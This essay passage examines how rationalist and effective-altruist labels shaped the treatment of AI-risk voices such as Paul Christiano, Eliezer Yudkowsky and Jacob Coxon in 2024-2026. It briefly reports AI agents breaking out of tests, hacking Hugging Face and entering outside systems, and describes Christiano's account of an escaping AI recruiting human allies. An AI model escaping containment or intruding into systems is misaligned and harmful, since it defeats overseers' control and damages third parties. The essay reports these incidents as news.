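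The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, cited a Washington Post report that he had been asked to resign. Fall left after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The anonymous objectors of 2024 had feared that effective altruists would undermine the institute's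 independence, but two years later the threat came from the government.

Burns's case shows that any one association can have a narrow effect. Mitchell's headline called him a "former Anthropic researcher", and if his past counted against him, the most likely reason is his old employer. Christiano had much better-known ties to people who worry about AI extinction, yet he continued to advise the same centre, CAISI, under Trump. *Paul Christiano*, his own short biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his role as a technical adviser at CAISI, his previous jobs and his doctorate, but uses none of the labels that reporters have given him.

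In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's safety and security committee. The foundation praised his government experience "spanning two administrations" and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were good enough. Because he remained a senior adviser at CAISI, he agreed to stay out of all its dealings with OpenAI and all its evaluations of AI models. Raimondo had hired him to run such evaluations, so he has lost more of his government work to an ordinary conflict of interest than to the complaint about effective altruism.

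Christiano's warnings were no milder than before. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three years, but warned that these figures were subjective and didn't come from a precise model. He expected that if companies built superhuman AI without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it, and most people could die. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

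Journalists again disagreed about what to call Christiano. Axios called him an "AI safety official" in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), while Ammon News used the older word, "doomer", in *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. He described how an AI system trying to escape control might recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, calls him an "AI safety researcher", and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him by the posts he has held. Patel also reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within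 a year if nothing slows down.

It's hard to find any lasting harm to Christiano from the association. He had a week of bad press, and he may have had to work with people who distrusted him. Other effects, such as a colleague being slow to help with a test, would be invisible. He received the post he was up for, so it's easier than usual to judge what would have happened without the association. He would probably have received the same post with less fuss.

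### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky was too well known to take a technical job quietly. By 2025 many people who followed AI knew him from a 2023 essay in Time magazine, in which he called for an enforced worldwide halt to large AI training runs, even at some risk of nuclear war. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if AI companies build something smarter than humans at everything, it will kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should therefore stop them. The same call for government action had made the Time essay notorious.

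The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, which ranks books without giving sales figures. Its place there shows that it sold well for serious non-fiction, but not how many people bought or finished it.

Several people who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had no connection with the rationalists. On Penguin's page for the book, the actor and writer Stephen Fry called it the most important book he had read for years and said he wanted to bring it to every political and corporate leader in the world. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the security expert Bruce Schneier also recommended it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed it while doubting that AI's current course would end in extinction. Publishers ask for such quotations and print only the favourable ones, so they don't show what the average reader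 thought, but they do show that people with reputations to protect were willing to publicly endorse a book by Yudkowsky.

American trade reviewers, who advise bookshops and libraries on what to stock, judged *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* much as they would any other book. According to the encyclopedia article on the book, Publishers Weekly called it a warning "that deserves to be reckoned with", but found some of the parables weak and noted that it presents very few opposing views. Kirkus Reviews called it timely and terrifying. Booklist gave it a starred review and praised its analysis.

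Longer reviews varied more. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, set aside the author and the cultural moment because, when a book claims that everyone is about to die, "the only question that matters" is whether it is right. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, began with a stranger episode in Yudkowsky's career. On April Fool's Day 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Kraus's title gives a more substantial objection, that the case depends on unsettled questions.

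*Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, gave more prominence to Yudkowsky's life story. The reviewer compared him to a figure from Greek tragedy. He had set out to build superhuman AI, realised that it might be deadly and devoted himself to warning people, but his descriptions of its power attracted some of those who went on to build it. The reviewer still thought the book ought to be a wake-up call and complained mainly that it was a chore to read.

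One of the harshest reviews appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that had published rationalists and their critics for years. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work and "marginally less condescending", but also much less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises it never fully explained. She knew the community's arguments well enough to compare the new versions with the old. She thought the book was meant for ordinary readers rather than people like her, and couldn't guess whether it would convince them. In *The New York Times*, the novelist Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual.

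Six of these eight reviewers focused mainly on the book's argument or how well the authors had presented it. Transformer's reviewer used Yudkowsky's background to tell a story about him but didn't treat it as a reason to ignore him. Only Marche's comparison played on the community's reputation as a cult, and it was partly a complaint about the prose. The count probably overstates how seriously Yudkowsky is taken, because an editor who considered him a crank could have ignored the book. Still, the most famous rationalist in the world published a book with an extreme thesis, and most of its reviewers engaged with that thesis.

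### Bernie Sanders and *The AI Doc*

On March 4, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, posted a video about whether AI would become smarter than humans and endanger them. He wrote that he had gone to Silicon Valley to ask "some of the leading AI experts", and the still in his post shows Yudkowsky speaking. Gyges (2026) reproduces the post in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, an October attack on Yudkowsky's influence over the field, and says that Yudkowsky is advising Sanders on AI policy, but the post shows only that Sanders interviewed him.

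Sanders helped Yudkowsky a little by calling him an "expert", which presented him to viewers as someone they should listen to without mentioning his background. A hostile introduction might have called him a self-taught blogger, or mentioned his Harry Potter story or the Zizians.

Yudkowsky also appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of advanced AI, which was on Netflix by October. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views, though that figure doesn't measure how many people saw the film or remembered Yudkowsky. The Inquirer focused more on Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who featured prominently in the trailer and had also appeared in a viral video with Sanders. It described a wider effort by people in AI safety to reach a mass audience, including through sponsored social media posts and work with popular presenters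 such as Hank Green. Yudkowsky was therefore one of several messengers in a campaign that had funding and professional help.

Sanders went further over the following months. On March 25 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes him warning about jobs, democracy, privacy and "our very survival as human beings". In September he became the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This came close to what Yudkowsky had demanded for years. But Sanders had heard similar warnings from many people, and it is hard to tell how much of his position came from Yudkowsky.

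Yudkowsky wasn't on the panel Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, lists the speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The subject was cooperation between the United States and China, which may fully explain the choice. But Sanders put Yudkowsky, a famous autodidact, in a video and people with university or institute titles on a panel, which is also what a politician would have done if he wanted his speakers' credentials to make him look more respectable.

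The panellists' titles as professors gave them little protection from critics. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), a podcast episode about the panel, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna presented it as the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism" and grouped Tegmark with "other x-riskers", meaning people preoccupied with existential risk. Leaving Yudkowsky out hadn't spared Sanders the association with doom, because his critics objected to what the professors were saying and already had labels for it.

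People inside AI companies know more about Yudkowsky than most of Sanders's viewers do, and some of them find him hard to deal with. In September, someone on X asked why executives and engineers so rarely responded publicly to Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments. Gyges quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who said the two weren't taken very seriously, partly because of their arrogance and their community's reputation for cultishness. He mocked Soares for looking at home on Tucker Carlson's talk show. But he also called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said he took him quite seriously, though he had to suppress an "immune reaction" to do so.

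That reaction is about the clearest description available of how Yudkowsky's reputation works against him. Roon wanted to consider the argument but found it hard to because of who was making it. Less patient colleagues may not try. It would be hard to blame the word "rationalist" for this, because roon didn't use it. He objected to how Yudkowsky and his friends behaved, or were said to behave.

### An official and an author

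Yudkowsky's reputation for being extreme is less of a problem for an author than it would be for an official. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a reputation puts off a third of the people who notice it. An official with a team of six loses the trust of two colleagues, one of whom may be the only person who knows how to run a particular test. An author loses a third of his potential readers, but if the reputation also doubles the number of people who hear about his book, he still has a third more potential readers than he would have had without it (2 × 2/3 = 4/3).

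The two jobs also call for different kinds of credibility. NIST's scientists needed to believe that Christiano would report a reassuring test result as readily as a frightening one, because a government evaluator's colleagues and the companies he tests can't simply ignore his conclusions. Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't expect neutrality from Yudkowsky, and they can ignore his arguments if they find them weak.

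Christiano's career is the best evidence that timing further complicates the comparison. Some reporters called him a doomer in both 2024 and 2026, and his forecasts, if anything, became more worrying. The 10% to 20% he had given for a takeover had no deadline, whereas the 15% he gave in 2026 covered only the next three years. In the spring of 2024 it was news that a government institute would employ somebody who talked like this. By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising that its new board member took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

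AI had changed a great deal in between. According to Christiano, OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to automate AI research completely within 18 months. Its agents had also broken out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. A company in that position could benefit from someone known for worrying about AI. Sanders had also seen several years of rapid progress before he looked for experts. Rethink Priorities' polling from 2024 shows that the public was already concerned about AI, but politicians had become more willing to act on that concern. Sanders might well have ignored Yudkowsky's book if Yudkowsky had published it in 2015.

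Because of these differences, two careers can't show whether a label does less harm to a person who accepts it, though there is one plausible reason to think it does. VentureBeat's story had force partly because it reported an association alongside a supposedly secret hiring process, which made the association look like something officials were hiding. A report that Yudkowsky is a rationalist would surprise no one. Anthropic invited more suspicion when Daniela Amodei distanced herself from effective altruism, because the company's connections with the movement were easy to find.

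Calling himself an effective altruist or a rationalist would probably not have helped Christiano in March 2024, because the employees who doubted his objectivity would have taken it as confirmation. He did better to let the Commerce Department describe his work and then do it. Some people at NIST might have trusted him more if he had explained which of effective altruism's priorities he shared and how he would keep them out of his measurements, which he could have done without adopting either label.

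Yudkowsky had no such choice. He founded LessWrong and wrote its central texts, so people would have associated him with it whatever he called himself. He also owes the community much of his influence. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", though this was not the effect Yudkowsky wanted. Without the community, he might have been spared the comparison with Scientology, but far fewer people in the AI industry would have grown up reading him, and probably no senator would have sought him out.

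## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash of September 2026

Hardly anyone outside AI safety had heard of Jacob Coxon before September 8, 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By X's count, the post had more than 100 million views within about a day. Colleagues said publicly that he was right, members of Congress took up the subject, and critics looked into his past and found that he had lived among rationalists in London and may have had a scholarship from Good Ventures. A wider attack on people who warn about AI began almost at once and soon reached the White House. Its main words were "effective altruism", "doomer" and "woke", and "rationalist" doesn't seem to have been among them.

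### A post from a park bench

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code before developers train its behavior. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), an article based on a Wall Street Journal profile, when he resigned he told colleagues in a Slack message that he feared human extinction unless the world coordinated to prevent it. He then sat on a park bench in San Francisco and posted his reasons to an account with fewer than a hundred followers.

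In the seven-post thread, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that those who make the technology sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this wasn't a marketing stunt. The next day he told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained anything by raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of the same recklessness.

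By the following afternoon, the Associated Press had published a story, which MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The response from inside Anthropic turned the resignation into a scandal. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team and used to work at MIRI, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI.

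Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment, announced his departure in 2024. According to paddo, Coxon's announcement drew 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would put Leike's at about 6 million. Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical Olympiad team with Coxon, quit Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and also warned that humanity might not survive, but his departure set off no comparable reaction.

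Timing explained some of the difference. OpenAI had admitted in July that a model it hadn't yet released broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents of its own, and in late August the evaluator METR revealed that the OpenAI case was worse than people had understood. Coxon called this "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". People who read his thread in September had already seen evidence that the companies couldn't always contain their models.

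Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes much of the debate's spread to Hubinger. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Other well-known people had been giving such numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate was 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But millions of people apparently learned only that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of everyone dying.

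Rationalists had long encouraged people to put a number on their fears, partly so that others could see how unsure they were. Inside an AI company, according to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can express enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. To people outside, it sounded more like being told before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The rationalists' habit thus made their warning frightening to a mass audience that had probably never heard of them and did not need to know where the habit came from. Axios introduced Hubinger by his job at Anthropic and did not mention MIRI.

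Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing the next week on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and many other lawmakers began asking for regulation. They didn't have to vouch for Coxon's friends, because he had introduced himself by his work at two AI companies and the public knew almost nothing else about him for the first few days.

### What people found in Coxon's past

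Coxon's time with rationalists is the best-supported finding, because he has more or less said so himself. The Journal talked to him and to people who knew him. As a schoolboy, he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on how a rogue AI could threaten humanity. He graduated from Cambridge in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and drifted into London's rationalist community. He lived at Newspeak House, a co-living space and event venue that attracted several people who later worked in AI, including Logan Graham, who now runs Anthropic's national security tests. Coxon tried trading commodities before going to OpenAI.

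He has since said that he identifies with rationalist thinking but not with some practices associated with the movement, such as polyamory and veganism. This is more useful than "rationalist-adjacent" because readers who distrust rationalists can decide which part matters to them. There is no sign that the admission harmed him. The article based on the profile is fairly kind to the community, describing it as known for valuing rigorous logic over political instinct. It also mentions the group's influence in government through Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind Brexit, which some British readers will have viewed less favourably.

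Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, gave a more hostile account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says he took the story more or less at face value until his son Zar looked into the details. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, before working on a leading AI model. Goertzel adds that the house, which calls itself a "college of political technology", has reportedly taken money from two funds run by effective altruists.

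Goertzel's most specific claim is that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme for people who want to improve the long-term future. The money came from Good Ventures, which stopped funding rationalist community building two years later. Goertzel relied on the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, which had read the foundation's filings. He didn't see a record of the award himself. The records that name individual recipients no longer seem to be public, and Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Such an odd sum looks more like it was copied from a document than invented, so the claim may well be true. But it rests on one organisation's reading of papers that others can't easily check.

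Even if every detail is right, the evidence doesn't support Goertzel's description of Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who "invades Big Tech" and waits for the best moment to speak. Goertzel points out that 80,000 Hours has for years advised people to join AI companies and change them from within. He also notes that Coxon told Time magazine he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*. Both facts are as consistent with an ordinary career as with a planned infiltration. Many people take a job knowing its dangers, hope somebody will deal with them, and leave when nobody does.

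The Journal's reporting suggests that this is roughly what happened. Will DePue, a former colleague, called Coxon a "normal researcher" who understood the risks as most of his peers did and was never the loudest critic. When members of OpenAI's safety team began to resign, Coxon noticed but wasn't alarmed, because he assumed that governments would slow things down if they had to. At Anthropic he raised his worries with his managers and thought about moving into safety research, but decided that even this would feel like "being complicit in the race". He also spent three years on pretraining, the work that makes models more capable, which would be an odd choice for someone who had joined the industry to stop it.

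Goertzel is more convincing when he objects to the simple version of the story, in which a programmer took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Coxon had known the argument that AI could cause human extinction since school and had lived among people who took it seriously, so he brought those ideas to his job. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that he is good at his work, and says he would probably hire Coxon to do pretraining if Coxon weren't a doomer.

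Goertzel's account appeared on September 15. The next day, Duncan (2026) published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long attack on the rationalists themselves. Duncan thinks the community's history of abuse and race science matters now that its alumni want the public to trust them about AI. Both pieces came too late to reduce the reach of Coxon's warning. paddo counted 169 million views by September 13, and the total had reached only 173 million by September 25, so about 98% of the views came before either piece was out. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so not every view represents a reader. But people who saw the thread in that first week almost certainly had no information about Newspeak House when they saw it.

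### The publicist

Another claim concerned Coxon's honesty. On September 24, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a copy of the announcement posted on the conservative forum Free Republic, cites unnamed "familiar sources". One of them, who supposedly had direct knowledge, said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's resignation.

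Coxon could have written the thread alone and hired a publicist the next morning, since a hundred million views and a full inbox are an obvious reason to want help with the calls. In that case his denial might have been true when he made it. The booking for Soares would matter more, because it would mean the firm knew what was coming. It could also be a coincidence, since Soares had written a bestseller about AI killing everyone and gives plenty of interviews. Coxon doesn't seem to have answered the report, and no document or named source has confirmed it.

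At least one person in AI safety did know that Coxon was thinking of leaving. Kokotajlo, who had worked with him at OpenAI, urged him to leave during a walk through the Berkeley campus, then helped spread his thread within minutes of its posting. Coxon therefore benefited from his connections with the community, whoever booked his interviews. His account had fewer than a hundred followers. Without those connections the thread might have gone unread, though Hubinger's reply and the frightening summer would probably have drawn attention to any Anthropic employee who resigned in the same way.

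### Counting the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated who was behind the criticism that followed, focusing mainly on X. Johnston isn't a neutral observer, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. With the help of AI tools, he searched for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each one appeared each day.

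Some critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR or argued that existing liability laws, which let people sue over harm a product has done, make new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thinks the interest in METR was also partly due to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which Amodei argued for controlling the speed of AI development. Controlling that speed would presumably require outsiders to measure what the models can do, which is METR's job.

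Much of the posting came from accounts with a political or financial interest in the subject. Johnston names the White House; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; two industry-linked political groups, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action; Alliance For The Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors; and *All-In*, a podcast with ties to the White House. Andreessen Horowitz also funds some of the political advocacy. The critics accused AI safety organisations of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston answers that the accusation applies equally to the critics. He concedes that AI safety groups also have plenty of money and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest.

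He also found accounts that don't fit the pattern. Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, posted heavily and have no known ties to the industry. Jim Stewartson, on the left, dismissed the fears as the industry's own hype. People with such different opinions are unlikely to be directed by the same organization.

Johnston's figures are good evidence of what this group of accounts was saying, but much weaker evidence of how the wider public reacted. He found the posts by searching for the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of the conversation was hostile. He searched partly with software, which can misclassify a joke or a quotation as an insult. A different list of keywords would have produced a different set of posts.

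The spike in attacks is hard to interpret because people were posting more about AI in general that week. Suppose an account normally posts about AI ten times a day, and two of those posts mock effective altruists. After Coxon resigns, it posts about AI a hundred times a day, and twenty of those posts mock effective altruists. A chart of the attacks would show a tenfold rise, even though the account still mocks effective altruists in one of every five posts about AI. Finding out whether accounts became more hostile would require comparing their attacks with their other posts about AI.

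The timing of the backlash does not prove coordination either. Investors, lobbyists and presidential aides who all oppose regulation will complain at the same time if a single event makes regulation more likely. Johnston argues convincingly that industry figures and their political allies did much to amplify the backlash. His stronger suggestion of a concerted campaign is plausible, but it would need better evidence, such as shared drafts or payments for posts.

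### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

During the backlash, an account belonging to the Pentagon declared that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. They had singled out a movement that only one or two in a hundred American adults could explain, as Rethink Priorities had found a year and a half earlier. The line must puzzle anyone who doesn't know the movement, because its name sounds like praise. The slogan works mainly by making whatever it contrasts with Americanism sound foreign.

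Goertzel wrote for people who follow AI, but he also expected some of them to need an introduction to effective altruism. He introduced it through Sam Bankman-Fried and returned to him several times. The word "rationalist" would have been less useful to him because the rationalists have no equally famous criminal, and the Zizians soon became known by their own name. Reading LessWrong also brings no funding to trace, while effective altruism has foundations that file accounts, so a critic can find specific grants and their amounts, as the Capital Research Center apparently did.

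It isn't known how often the 10,000 posts contained the word "rationalist". Johnston describes attacks on effective altruists, doomers, the woke left and METR, and a search for those terms would find "rationalist" only in posts that also used one of them. Hindustan Times republished the Journal's profile of Coxon as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), under a full headline that said he had become "the Face of AI Safety". The Information's newsletter for the technology industry ran the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Headlines from Axios and the Associated Press called him a whistleblower and a researcher, respectively, and Goertzel's tied him to effective altruism. None of these headlines called him a rationalist, although rationalism is the only one of these movements he has reportedly said he identifies with at all.

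Coxon disliked the words that journalists did use, but by then he had little hope of changing them. He rejected "whistleblower" because, he said, he had only repeated in public what researchers say in private, and he told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

"Woke" is the strangest of the three words, because newspapers had earlier associated Scott Alexander's blog and the Manifest conference with racism. Now opponents on the right were describing people from overlapping circles as part of the woke left. Critics could find examples to support either description, since effective altruists and AI researchers vary in their politics and many vote for Democrats. But the change probably had more to do with who was criticizing them. In 2026 the opponents of regulation wanted Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and calling someone a "rationalist" doesn't identify their party.

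The word "rationalist" therefore seems to have done little damage in September 2026, though rationalists were still criticized under other labels. These critics consider a LessWrong user who works at an AI safety nonprofit a "doomer", and probably an "effective altruist" as well, whatever that person identifies as. The same people would have faced the same insults if the community had changed its name years ago. At least one of Johnston's nine categories wasn't about reputation, since a person can believe that ordinary lawsuits will keep AI companies careful without having any opinion of Berkeley's rationalists.

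### Did the attack work?

Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways, and his best example was the White House's participation. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX" and said that a capable president was enough of a guardrail. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was gentler, admiring Coxon's courage but calling talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. China dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

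Most of the other evidence points the opposite way. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, found that the salience of AI, meaning how much it is on people's minds, had risen more in one week than in the whole previous year. Johnston's source for this is a social media post. Salience also doesn't measure agreement, and people could think more about AI while dismissing Coxon as a crank. The rise came from the news as a whole, including the attacks on him, and some people must have learned of his resignation only through those attacks. Still, the rise suggests that the campaign to persuade Americans that there was nothing to discuss had started badly.

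The AI companies' leaders weren't scared off either, and evidently feared being called doomers less than they feared the alternatives. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all endorsed developing ways of "pacing" the most advanced AI, so that it doesn't get out of control once it starts to develop itself. Coxon can't take all the credit, because more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July. But in September the chief executives endorsed it while the issue had national attention and people close to the White House were calling such views a cult. The executives may have had selfish motives. Some people suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing in the weeks before a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

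The midterm elections on November 3, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, were a rough test of the backlash among voters. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly and pro-safety groups had done well. At least two of the groups that Johnston found amplifying the backlash, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, are on the industry's side, and their messages about effective altruism evidently didn't save their candidates.

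Little more can be concluded from the result. When an election goes so heavily to one party, a group's record depends a good deal on which candidates it picked, not only on what it said. Americans had also been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before most of them heard about extinction, as Axios pointed out in the week of Coxon's resignation. A voter in a town with a new data centre could vote against the industry's candidate without having an opinion on superintelligence. The attack on effective altruists may have failed to persuade such voters, or never reached them.

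Politico and the media critic Jeff Jarvis used "doomer" for opposite sides of the election. Politico announced in its headline that the AI doomers had won, but in the subheading it credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Jarvis approved of the second description and was furious about the first. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) argues that the real doomers are the people who build AI, say that it could destroy humanity and conclude that they should have unfettered control of it. He considers them the villains and was glad that they had lost.

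By November, industry lobbyists used "doomer" for people who wanted AI regulated, Politico used it for a winning coalition that included parents worried about chatbots, and Jarvis used it for the heads of the companies that the coalition had opposed. The word could still be rude, but readers could no longer infer much about anyone's beliefs from it. It was probably not much of a handicap with the public either, since a national publication was using it for the winners of an election.

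The backlash was more likely to influence Trump and his advisers than voters. Transformer thought that strong AI legislation had become far more likely under the new Congress, which sits from January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A slogan about Americanism could therefore matter without persuading voters, if it helped the president and his advisers to see AI safety as an enemy's project. Even with them, the label may have changed little, because Trump would probably have opposed the same bill if its supporters had no ties to effective altruism. He had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of returning to office in January 2025, long before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and his "hoax" post was about the danger itself.

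## Whether a rationalist background is a reason to discount a warning

Much of the September backlash was name-calling, but it raised the fair question of whether warnings about AI should carry less weight if many of the people who give them learned to fear AI in the same small community. To some extent they should. A rationalist background is a good reason to be less impressed by how many of these people agree and by the odds they quote, but it is no reason to think that AI is safe.

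### Suspicion of the messengers

On September 17, Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that he wasn't qualified to give definitive answers about AI and was looking for people who at least knew the subject and argued in good faith. A layman can't easily judge the technical claims, so he has to judge the people making them. Marshall had just read about Coxon's years among London's rationalists, and he kept noticing how many of the people who expect AI to wipe out humanity came from the same circles. This bothered him because he finds the popular versions of their ideas absurd, but he refused to conclude that AI is fine.

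That position is defensible, because people who are wrong about things you can check deserve less trust about things you can't. It is harder to work out how much less to trust them and what to believe instead.

Ian Duncan, a software engineer, worries more about power than about odd ideas. He writes that the rationalist community's alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means, and that friendships, grants and love affairs connect these organisations. He calls the people involved a social scene and doesn't accuse anyone of secretly coordinating, but he objects to such a small circle judging its own claims.

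His most vivid example is the Secular Solstice held in Berkeley in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, some of them employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it. The chandeliers dimmed one by one, and at the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who created the ritual and helps run LessWrong, told the room in a breaking voice that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. Someone who has sat through that with their friends may find it hard to tell them that they put the chance at 1%. The ceremony is a reason to doubt that everyone in the room reached their opinion separately, though it has no bearing on what AI can do.

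Duncan's argument is strongest when someone must make an official judgement, such as whether a new model is safe to release. An evaluator with many friends in the field might exaggerate a danger those friends believe in, or go easy on a company because some of them work there. The public can't tell which way the friendships bias the evaluator, so it makes sense to have some evaluators from elsewhere, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

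Gyges goes much further, calling AI safety mostly a "sex cult" and, in effect, everyone in the field outside its core a smokescreen for the core group's ideas. Guests of Ed Zitron, a podcaster and critic of the AI industry, have also called the field a cult. The Zizian killings and the abuse allegations help explain why the word appeals to critics. But how people in Berkeley have treated each other is very weak evidence about whether a machine will do what its makers want. It matters more to anyone deciding whether to hire or fund them.

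The smokescreen theory is also hard to disprove. Worried experts with no ties to the community would normally count against the idea that the worry belongs to a cult, but Gyges can treat each of them as part of the smokescreen. To show Yudkowsky's influence, Gyges says that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel so that they could fund DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. But if contact with Yudkowsky discredits a person's opinion of AI, it discredits some of the people who built the industry along with those who want to stop it.

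### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted stories of extinction by AI since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that people who fear AI share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He says they start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding one dubious assumption after another. It is fair to check any argument for this. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, all five hold only about a third of the time. The aside about membership is different because it criticizes the people, not their reasoning.

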